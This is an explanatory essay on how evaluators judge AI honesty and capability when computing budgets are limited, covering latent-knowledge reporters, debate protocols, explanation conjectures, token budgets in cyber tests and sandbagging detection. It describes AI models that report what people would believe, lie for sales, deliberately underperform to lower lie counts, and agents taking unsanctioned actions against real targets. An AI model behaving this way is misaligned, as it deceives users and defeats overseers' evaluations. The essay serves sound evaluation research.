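An evaluator who wants to know whether a false statement was a lie has to find out what the speaker could have computed. This is easy for the factors of 1591, because the evaluator can find them too. But a system may have worked out things that the evaluator can neither observe nor compute, so the evaluator cannot check its answers about them.

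### Two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its main part is a predictor, a network that takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the tampering somewhere.

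To get at this latent knowledge, developers could add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple cases, in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases that nobody can label. But two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

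- **The direct translator** finds the facts in the predictor's activity and puts them into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator checks which point has the diamond.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person who watched the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In simple cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters agree. When a thief has fooled the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the simulator scores better than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

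Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows something, but they don't define knowledge. For example, some feature of the model's computation should track the fact, and the model should perform better because of this. They also want the model to run about as fast with the reporter as without it. The aim is therefore to extract what the model has already computed, which excludes facts it could work out only with much more time.

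### Favouring the cheaper computation

Since both reporters get the same training score, developers need another reason to prefer the translator. One idea is to penalise computation. To answer even one question, the simulator has to run a model of how a person interprets the whole scene, while the translator may only need to look up something the predictor has already computed.

But the amount of computation the translator needs depends on the size of the predictor, while the amount the simulator needs depends on the person it simulates. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ variables, where answering almost any question might mean reading a great many of them. A person's understanding of the vault doesn't get more complicated as the predictor grows, so past some size the simulator may need less computation than the translator.

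Suppose an evaluator tests whether a number is prime by dividing it by the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on up to its square root, but stops after five divisions and calls the number prime if she has found no factor. She trains a system on the numbers from 12 to 168. All her labels are correct, because every composite number below 169 has a factor no greater than 11, the fifth prime. A system that copies her method and an honest one that always continues to the square root do exactly the same divisions in training, so a penalty on computation can't distinguish between them. Asked about 1591, the copier answers "prime" after five divisions and the honest system answers "composite" after twelve, so the dishonest answer takes less computation.

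The penalty would work if the honest system had already found the factors for some other purpose and only had to look them up. This is the main hope for the approach, because reasoning about the world involves many problems that are very hard to solve exactly. A translator can reuse the predictor's solutions, while a simulator has to start again. But the training cases would have to include problems of this kind, and the translator would have to gain from them. Both reporters might fail on an encrypted message, for instance, in which case including it wouldn't help the translator. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of training cases would give the translator a large enough advantage.

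"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out what the camera shows, so an honest reporter should be able to stop earlier. This fails if a robber first rigs the camera perfectly and decides later whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, what people will believe is already determined, but where the diamond will be is not. A reporter that gives the answer people will believe can therefore stop before an honest one, and it will say that the diamond is safe even if the robber then steals it.

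In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method could solve the problem in the worst case, meaning no matter how training shapes the model.

### A theorem about feedback

A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes part of this argument. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect variables that affect one another. Some variables are random, one is the agent's decision, and one is its reward. The arrows into the decision show what the agent observes.

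In the paper's example, an AI weather reporter sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and somebody asks it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI can make a good guess. But nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can't make the reward depend on it.

The paper uses one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the agent represents it. An answer is truthful if it is correct in the first diagram. Honesty depends on the second:

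- An answer is honest if, given what the agent observes, no other answer is more probable according to the agent's own diagram.

The theorem assumes that an evaluator rewards whatever answer she thinks is right, and that she is never wrong in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. It also assumes that the training method does not favour any agent that behaves perfectly in training over another. The method may then produce an agent that says what the evaluator would believe. No method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent.

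The proof compares two goals. One rewards the agent for giving the most probable answer, and the other rewards it for agreeing with the evaluator. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals there. Outside training, in the situation where she is wrong, the best behaviour for one goal is bad for the other. An agent that pursues agreement perfectly everywhere still has a faultless training record, so that record alone gives no grounds for rejecting the agent.

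The word "may" matters because the theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such an agent. It also doesn't rule out methods that look at more than behaviour, such as probes or penalties on computation. The paper has a stronger result for evaluators who make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict. In that case, every agent that earns the maximum reward is dishonest.

### If computing power is limited

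The paper assumes that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world, and explicitly sets aside differences in computing power. Its definition of honesty is therefore an ideal one, and some of its results depend more than others on this idealization.

The definition itself gives strange results for agents with limited computing power. The smaller prime factor of the 270-digit number in the earlier example ends in 3. If an agent's diagram includes the rules of arithmetic, the number makes "3" certain, so "3" is the only honest answer when the agent is asked for that digit. An agent that can't factor the number would then be dishonest whenever it guessed wrong. We could fix this by calling an answer honest if the agent would find no other answer more probable after any computation within a stated budget.

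The paper also proves that sufficiently capable agents with enough information are honest exactly when they are truthful. This equivalence doesn't hold for limited agents, which may have all the information they need and still be unable to compute the answer.

The result about an evaluator's predictable mistakes becomes weaker when the agent has limited computing power, because the agent can copy those mistakes only if it has enough to predict them.

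The main theorem still largely holds. Its proof requires only two agents that behave alike in training and differently elsewhere, and a budget of twelve divisions is enough for both of the prime-testing systems above. The evaluator in that example has all the information she needs but errs because she runs out of divisions. Similarly, in one of the paper's own examples, a human engineer marking code as correct or incorrect misses subtle bugs even though she has the code in front of her.

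Limits on computation could still help if the simulator needed more computation than the system has, because training could not then produce it. The problem is most serious when the system has far more computing power than its evaluator, but these limits are least likely to help then, because the system can usually work out what she would conclude.

### Debate and hidden flaws

An evaluator who can't check an answer may still be able to judge an argument about it. In AI debate, one system defends an answer and another attacks it in front of a judge with less computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written a long, complicated software change. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a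 step that calls a library. The judge then only has to check which version of the library the company uses.

Earlier theory showed that a limited judge can settle very hard problems through debate if both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, which creates the obfuscated arguments problem that Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had appeared in experiments. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones, so that the argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find.

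For example, we can often prove that a number is composite without finding a factor. If an odd number *p* is prime, then dividing 2^(*p*−1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁵⁹⁰ by 1591 leaves 471, so 1591 isn't prime. This calculation takes ten squarings and five doublings if we keep only the remainder at each step, and it doesn't reveal the factors, 37 and 43. For a 270-digit number, Miller–Rabin, a more reliable test of the same kind, needs roughly 900 squarings per round, which a laptop does almost instantly. Factoring such a number takes vastly more work.

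Suppose that Alice wants the judge to believe that 1591 is prime, and Bob opposes her. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice divides the possible factors into the ranges 2–10, 11–20, 21–30 and 31–39, and claims that none of the four contains a factor. (If 1591 is composite, it must have a factor below its square root, which is just under 40.)
2. Bob chooses the claim that he thinks is false.
3. Alice divides that range into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.
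4. They continue until one candidate is left, and the judge checks it with a single division.

Bob wins if he chooses 31–39 and keeps following the range that contains 37. He can do this with 1591 because he can find the factor himself, but he can't find a factor of the 270-digit number. If Alice makes ten ranges each time, that debate lasts about 135 rounds, and Bob has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly in each. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she can win without knowing. The judge will still rule for her even though both debaters can run the quick test and be sure that one of her claims is false.

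The judge can't reject every argument of this form, because an honest Alice could make the same claims about a number that really is prime.

### Estimating where the flaw is

An earlier answer to this problem was to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, but such an argument can be extremely long. In prover-estimator debate, Bob instead gives a probability distribution over which claims are true, and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns money if she is right and loses money if she is wrong, and the amount is proportional to Bob's error.

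In the debate about 1591, if Bob can't find the factor, he can say that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each claim a 75% probability of being true, and zero probability to all four being true, which fits his view that 1591 is composite.

Suppose Alice picks a claim and says that 75% is too low, and the judge then decides whether the claim is true. She earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 if it is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. If she knows no more than Bob about where the factor is, she picks a true claim three times in four, so her average profit is (3/4 × 0.25) − (1/4 × 0.75) = 0. She can profit on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is, so she gains nothing from a flaw that she has hidden from herself.

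The general result uses computational indistinguishability, the idea behind simulators in zero-knowledge proofs. Bob's probabilities can be wrong as long as Alice, with her computing power, can't on average tell the true answers apart from answers drawn from those probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can do this with not much more computation than hers.

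The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice has enough computing power to run a test that distinguishes his answers from the true ones, the proof adjusts his probabilities to counter that test. Only a limited number of adjustments are possible, so the resulting Bob stays fairly small. Nobody can carry out this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would still have to find him through training.

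This Bob's size is proportional to *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims that Alice makes at each step. The second factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few claims at each step.

For an honest Alice to win, her argument has to meet two conditions. She must be able to answer correctly every smaller question it may lead to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an AI which can do this in some sense "knows" the answer, which is a resource-bounded definition of knowledge with a strict test. The argument must also be stable:

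- An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of changing, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε.

Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies support it. Overturning two of the eight removes the majority. If we choose those two at random, each of the eight has a 25% chance of being overturned and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. It is still 4 for eight hundred out of twelve hundred studies. Alice's conclusion that a number has no factors is false if any one of her claims is false. If she makes one claim for each of a hundred ranges, and exactly one claim, chosen at random, is false, then each has a 1% chance of being false and the conclusion is certain to be false, so ρ is 100.

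Stability prevents a dishonest Bob from spreading a large error over many claims. Suppose the number is prime and Bob says it isn't. He is wrong by 100 percentage points about the conclusion, but by only 25 about each of the four claims. If each claim is split into four again, his error on each falls to about 6 points. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes in every round, but the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is still only 1/ρ^(*d*+1) after *d* rounds. With three rounds, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and one in a hundred million when ρ is 100, and rewards that small are useless for training.

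An honest Alice needs only one stable argument, so she can give up on ranges and look for another argument. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because an unstable true argument may look the same as an unstable false one. They suggest using a computer proof checker for steps that depend on exact reasoning, such as those in mathematics, and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the error.

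The theorem concerns average rewards, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong. The evaluator can judge a system stronger than herself only because a second system, with computing power comparable to the first, does the estimating for her.

### Does every regularity have a reason?

An evaluator might instead try to explain how a system produces its answers. In the vault example, the predictor usually forecasts footage of the diamond because the diamond is there, but it would forecast the same footage if somebody had rigged the camera. If we had an explanation of why the footage normally shows a diamond, we could check whether it also covers the case where the camera is rigged. This is possible only if such explanations exist and are short enough to check.

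*A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the work on the vault, turns this into a mathematical conjecture. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect to find out why.

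The formal version is about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. A circuit *C* maps 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits. It has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

For *n* = 10, just over a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of them would have about a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand cases, and the chance of having none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. So a circuit with the property needs some explanation. One that flips every bit has an obvious explanation, because the ten zeros at the end become ten ones. The conjecture is that there is always something to point to:

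- There is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit *C* and an explanation, and accepts or rejects.
- For every circuit with the property *P*, there is an explanation of polynomial length that the verifier accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no explanation that it accepts.

These explanations are weaker than proofs. For example, a circuit might leave its first *n* bits alone and scramble the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. By a rough calculation, such a circuit has about a 37% chance of having the property, so it would not be surprising if it did. The verifier should accept this observation as an explanation, even though most such circuits lack the property. If the conjecture required the verifier to be right about every circuit, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most theorists doubt that NP = coNP, because it would mean that every puzzle in NP without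 a solution has a short, easily checked proof that none exists.

The centre's first attempt used circuits that output 1 for every input. This was too easy, because a verifier could try a few random inputs and ignore the explanation. Trying random inputs doesn't help with the property *P*. For *n* = 100, a circuit could violate *P* on 2¹⁰⁰ inputs and a random search would still be very unlikely to find one.

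A trained network is also surprising, since it performs far better than a random one. The Alignment Research Center wants to explain this fully, and says it might lose faith that networks can be explained if the conjecture turned out to be false. If the conjecture is true, the center thinks it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

The explanations needn't make sense to a person. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as long and unreadable as the network itself, because an algorithm reads it. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. An evaluator who only runs the system on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to see one catastrophe. If an explanation shows that the three conditions are independent, she can estimate each probability separately,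 using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

Even if a short explanation exists, someone still has to find it. The centre proposes a second principle, that an algorithm which watches a network's training can build the explanation in about the time the training takes. If so, producing the explanation would roughly double the computing time the developer needs, and an outside evaluator who sees only the finished network may be unable to produce it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviour is provably undetectable to any evaluator with realistic computing power who studies a system only from outside.

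An evaluator who can explain a network also needs a way to tell two mechanisms apart. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the hope of detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reason, as the diamond's owner needs to do. It says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold while the centre studies why networks perform well.

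### When computing power isn't the obstacle

Some obstacles remain even if everyone has unlimited computing power. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach agreement. In this setting, *N* agents estimate *M* objectives, where an objective can be any quantity between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates of every objective are very likely to be within ε of each other.

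The agents are logically omniscient. In the worst case, they still have to exchange a number of bits that grows at least as fast as:

- *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

Going from two agents to twenty multiplies the amount they must communicate by a hundred, and each new objective adds to the total. More computing power makes no difference, because the limit is on communication.

The number of possible states of the world also matters for one natural class of methods, in which the agents first talk until they share a common starting point and no single bit can change anyone's beliefs by more than a fixed factor. A situation with fifty independent yes-or-no features has about 10¹⁵ possible states. If the agents' initial beliefs are moderately far apart, they must exchange on the order of 10¹⁴ bits in the worst case. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi,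 2025), adds that computationally limited agents with noisy messages face further exponential slowdowns.

These results are about agreement between cooperative agents, who may agree on something false. They also barely limit an evaluator with a single question. With one objective and two agents, the general bound is only a few bits, since about seven are enough to state a number to within one percentage point. "Is the diamond still in the room?" needs a one-bit answer, and the difficulty is knowing which reporter gave it. An evaluator who wants to know everything that a system knows faces both this difficulty and the need for more communication, but can reduce the communication by asking only a few important questions.

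## What does each definition change in the result of an evaluation?

The choice of definition can change the result of a test even when everyone agrees on what the model did. In a hypothetical honesty test, an evaluator gives a language model some product documents and has it answer 100 customer questions. The correct answers all follow from the documents. The model earns a reward for each sale, and 30 of its answers are false. The evaluator then asks the same questions without the reward. Of the 30 questions it first answered falsely, the model now answers 8 correctly at once and 12 more only after long reasoning. It never answers the other 10 correctly.

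We can hold intent fixed to see what difference knowledge makes. Suppose that whenever the model makes a false statement, it aims to get the customer to accept that statement, and would still do so if it had worked out the truth. Suppose also that these statements regularly mislead customers and increase sales.

| Definition | Lies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 30 | All 30 statements fit a regular pattern that misleads customers and increases sales |
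| Ideal | 30 | The documents imply that all 30 statements are false |
| Resource-bounded, short budget | 8 | The model can tell at once that 8 are false |
| Resource-bounded, long budget | 20 | The model can work out that 20 are false |

The behavioural and ideal counts agree only by coincidence, because the behavioural count depends on what happens to the customers and the ideal count depends on what is in the documents. If the documents had lacked the answers to 5 of the 30 questions, the ideal count would be 25 and the behavioural count would still be 30. If instead the customers had believed nothing they were told, the behavioural count would be zero and the ideal count would still be 30.

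The two resource-bounded counts describe the same model and the same statements. The count of 20 is correct if the model could reason at length when it talked to the customers, and the count of 8 is correct if it had to answer immediately.

### Blaming and excusing the wrong systems

The behavioural and ideal counts both include 10 statements that the model could not have known were false. The model is still at fault for these, since by assumption it would have said the same thing if it had known, but they need a different remedy. Suppose the developer retrains the model until it no longer aims to mislead anyone. It corrects the 20 statements it can check but still gets the 10 it can't check wrong. If those mistakes happen to help sales, an evaluator who uses either definition will report 10 lies by a model that has become honest. The developer may then keep trying to fix the model's motives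 instead of training it to say when it doesn't know.

A budget that is too short makes the count too low. If the model could have reasoned at length before it answered the customers, a count of 8 leaves out 12 falsehoods that it could have caught.

A resource-bounded count can also make a weak model look honest. Suppose a weaker model takes the same test, making 30 false statements and 21 true ones and declining to answer the other 49 questions. When the evaluator asks again without the reward and with the long budget, it answers the same 21 correctly but only 6 of the 30. It is therefore counted as telling 6 lies, compared with 20 for the stronger model. But the stronger model can answer 90 questions (the 70 it answered truthfully and the 20 it lied about) and the weaker model only 27, so each lies on about 22% of the questions it can answer. MASK's normalised score makes a similar correction.

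Counting only the computation that a model actually did would reward it for not thinking, as with the sales agent that never opened the contract. If the model answered customers without thinking, its count of lies would fall from 20 to 8. Counting the computation available to the model removes this reward, but the model could still lower its count by becoming unable to work out the inconvenient answers. If the stronger model lost its ability to answer the 12 questions that need long reasoning, it would lie about only 8 of the 78 questions it could still answer, or 10%. An evaluator who also reports the behavioural count would see that it is still 30.

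### Overstating and understating danger

The same choice affects tests of dangerous abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had three OpenAI models try to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network had strong security controls, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of the models succeeded in every run they completed, and the third never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time and cost of a typical success.

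| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Under an ideal definition, all three models knew how to break in if a route followed from what they could find out about the network, and so did any much weaker model with the same access. This definition overstates the danger from nearly every system, and an evaluator using it could not detect any change from one model to the next.

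The pass rate alone also doesn't show how the models would perform under a spending limit. Both Astra models score 100%, but with a limit of $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded about half the time and GPT-6 Astra less than half. With a limit of $50, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had at least one success, since its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show that it lacks the ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and that the results as a whole are "a floor, not a ceiling". However, some test conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

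An evaluation with a small token budget can greatly underestimate how dangerous a model is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. On a set of short cyber tasks, one recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. The apparent trend of progress across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens finished a longer simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

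A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

### When more budget helps

More tokens help more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with larger token budgets than evaluators normally use.

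| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
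| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the top two benchmarks varied greatly between models, and newer models generally did better than older ones with large budgets. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, concludes that a raw score is enough when a larger budget barely changes it. When a larger budget changes the score a lot, the measure has to take the budget into account.

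A flat result also needs careful interpretation. In the HealthBench test, a program stopped each attempt once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, every attempt ended this way before using up its 10 million tokens. The experiment therefore shows that these models soon run out of new answers under this procedure, but not what they could do with 10 million tokens of useful work. Evaluators should report how much of the budget a model used as well as how much it was allowed.

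An evaluation's result also depends on how answers are collected from the model. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit repeated answers and counted a question as solved if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when a program marked each submission right or wrong before the next. In the second case, some of the information came from the program. Dividing the same total budget among ten separate attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average score from 42% to 61%.

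Whether to count successes that took feedback or repeated attempts depends on the claim being tested. Someone who breaks into a network finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, so both are realistic in a test of hacking. In an honesty test, nobody tells the model which of its answers is true. If it answers ten times, is right once and can't pick out the right answer, it doesn't know the answer in the sense needed for lying.

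### Elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a system to show what it knows or can do. A low score may mean that the system lacks the ability, or that the evaluator did too little to bring it out. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that an evaluator can't tell from a pass rate alone how much more an engineer could get from the model by adapting it to the task.

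A system may also sandbag, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines as deliberately suppressing a capability on an evaluation. Sandbagging affects resource-bounded definitions more than the others because they depend on what the system shows it can compute. In the invented test, the model could reduce its resource-bounded count from 20 lies to none by giving wrong answers when the evaluator asks without the reward. The behavioural and ideal counts would stay at 30. A resource-bounded count is therefore a lower limit on the number of lies unless the evaluator has reason to think the model is trying.

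A purely behavioural measurement can sometimes show that a system was able to identify the right answers within the test's budget, even when it gave wrong ones. Neuropsychologists use multiple-choice tests this way to catch people who fake memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 5 right has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them, since guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a million tests.

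The method works only on systems that sandbag clumsily. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, small models told to underperform favoured options in particular positions rather than avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) looks for this kind of pattern, but warns that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of answers expected from a model that really doesn't know.

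In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of researchers trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Changing the prompts did not reliably recover the hidden abilities. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. An improvement after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging.

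Training the model on a demonstration makes it harder to say what the original model knew. One demonstration can't contain the answers to a whole test, so a large gain suggests that the model already had most of the ability. But the demonstration may also teach an honest model the expected format or a better approach. The evaluator can safely report what the model can do after the training, which is what matters if other people will be able to train it.

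Probes can be used to look for concealment more directly. However, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that probes work better on some models than on others and generalise poorly across types of deception.

### What a budget-aware report would state

To interpret "the model told 20 lies", a reader needs to know how the evaluator got that number. The table gives this information for the invented test, using invented details.

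| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question family | 100 questions drawn at random from 5,000 about product documents; every answer follows from the documents |
| Access | Answers and chain of thought, but not activations; no further training; the same safeguards as in public use |
| Budget | 20,000 tokens per question, with and without the reward; no tools |
| Extractor | All 100 questions asked again without the reward, three times each and with no feedback; the model must be right all three times |
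| Curve | Of the 30 false statements, the model could identify 8 with no working, 15 with 1,000 tokens, 19 with 5,000 and 20 with 20,000 |

How far the result extends depends on the question family. Because the evaluator drew the questions at random, 20 lies in 100 answers suggest a rate of very roughly 12% to 28% across all 5,000 questions, but they are not reliable evidence about lies in medical advice.

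The entry for access shows which methods the evaluator could not try. An evaluator who can read activations or train the model is more likely to find concealed knowledge. The entry should also record whether safeguards were on. If they were, the test measured what a member of the public can get the model to do, rather than what the model can do without them.

The extractor is the whole procedure for getting answers from the model, including the wording of the questions, the number of attempts, any feedback and the rule for deciding whether the model knows an answer. Requiring three correct answers out of three counts fewer answers as known than accepting one out of three.

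The curve shows that "never" in the invented test meant "not within 20,000 tokens". The curve has nearly flattened, so doubling the budget would probably add few lies to the count, though a better extractor might add some. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model do harder tasks. A report should also give the number of runs behind each part of the curve. In its tests of Claude Mythos Preview and earlier models, AISI ran some of the older models 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only 5 times with up to 100 million, and marked the change on its graph.

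McFadyen and colleagues recommend using the same procedure and the same wide range of budgets to compare models of different ages. Otherwise a newer model may seem no better than its predecessor only because the test ended before its advantage appeared.

### Reasons to keep the other measures

The full report on the invented test requires 1,200 further answers, from asking 100 questions three times at each of four budgets. The behavioural count needs only the original 100 answers and some evidence of their effect on customers. Behavioural measures are also easier to agree on, because two evaluators who disagree about whether language models have beliefs can still agree that 30 false statements misled customers. And a model can't lower the behavioural count by pretending afterwards not to know the answers.

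Experiments by Yuan and colleagues suggest that behavioural counts can still depend on how much the model reasoned before it answered, so the evaluator should state the reasoning budget too.

Ideal definitions are useful in proofs. The theorem about feedback in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is simple partly because its proof doesn't have to track what each agent has had time to compute. Its conclusion still largely holds for resource-bounded agents.

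They also give a cautious upper limit on what a system can know. If an answer doesn't follow from a system's information, the system can't do better than an informed guess on any budget. For example, suppose someone encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and uses the key only once. Without the key, a reader can't rule out any message of that length. An evaluator can say that no model will decrypt it from the ciphertext alone, and this claim doesn't rest on a hardness assumption that might later prove false. In the invented test, the same reasoning shows that the count of lies can't exceed 30 on any budget.

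The limit is often too high to be useful. A model trained on much of the internet has information that implies many dangerous facts, and a model that can search or run experiments can get more information.

### Matching the definition to the decision

A claim that a model can't do something harmful needs a resource-bounded definition that allows for at least the money, tools and attempts a plausible attacker would have. An ideal definition is better in the rare cases where the necessary information is missing altogether.

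Honesty tests also need a resource-bounded definition. The model should have the same budget when it makes a statement as when the test checks what it knows. Evaluators should report the behavioural count of falsehoods alongside the result, because that count includes falsehoods the model couldn't have detected and makes it harder for a model to benefit from feigning ignorance.

**Incident reviews.** A review should start with what the system did, who was misled and what harm followed. AISI investigated such an incident in 2026, after agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Reviewers should judge whether an agent could have known its actions were wrong from the tokens, tools and notes it had at the time. If they can restore the agent's state from just before the action, they can question it. Rerunning the agent with ten times the budget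 shows whether more thinking would have prevented the incident. An ideal definition is especially misleading in a review because, once investigators have spent weeks putting the logs together, almost everything seems to follow from the information the agent had.

Release decisions need more than one kind of evidence. Behavioural tests of the finished product, with its safeguards on, show what ordinary users will encounter. Resource-bounded tests with the safeguards off show what could happen if somebody got around them. If results are still rising at the largest budget tested, the developer doesn't know how high they would go and should plan for a higher result.

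OpenAI took a cautious approach of this kind before it released Astra. A model can reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level, and it strengthened its testing of safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof that the model had the ability. Using an ideal definition would have been even more cautious, but it would put nearly every model at the Critical level, so it couldn't help anyone decide which ones to release.

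A decision to release can also go out of date without any change to the model's weights. In 2024, AISI advised testing when new tools or new methods for eliciting capabilities arrive. Either can let the same model do more with the same number of tokens, so the developer should measure the curve again.
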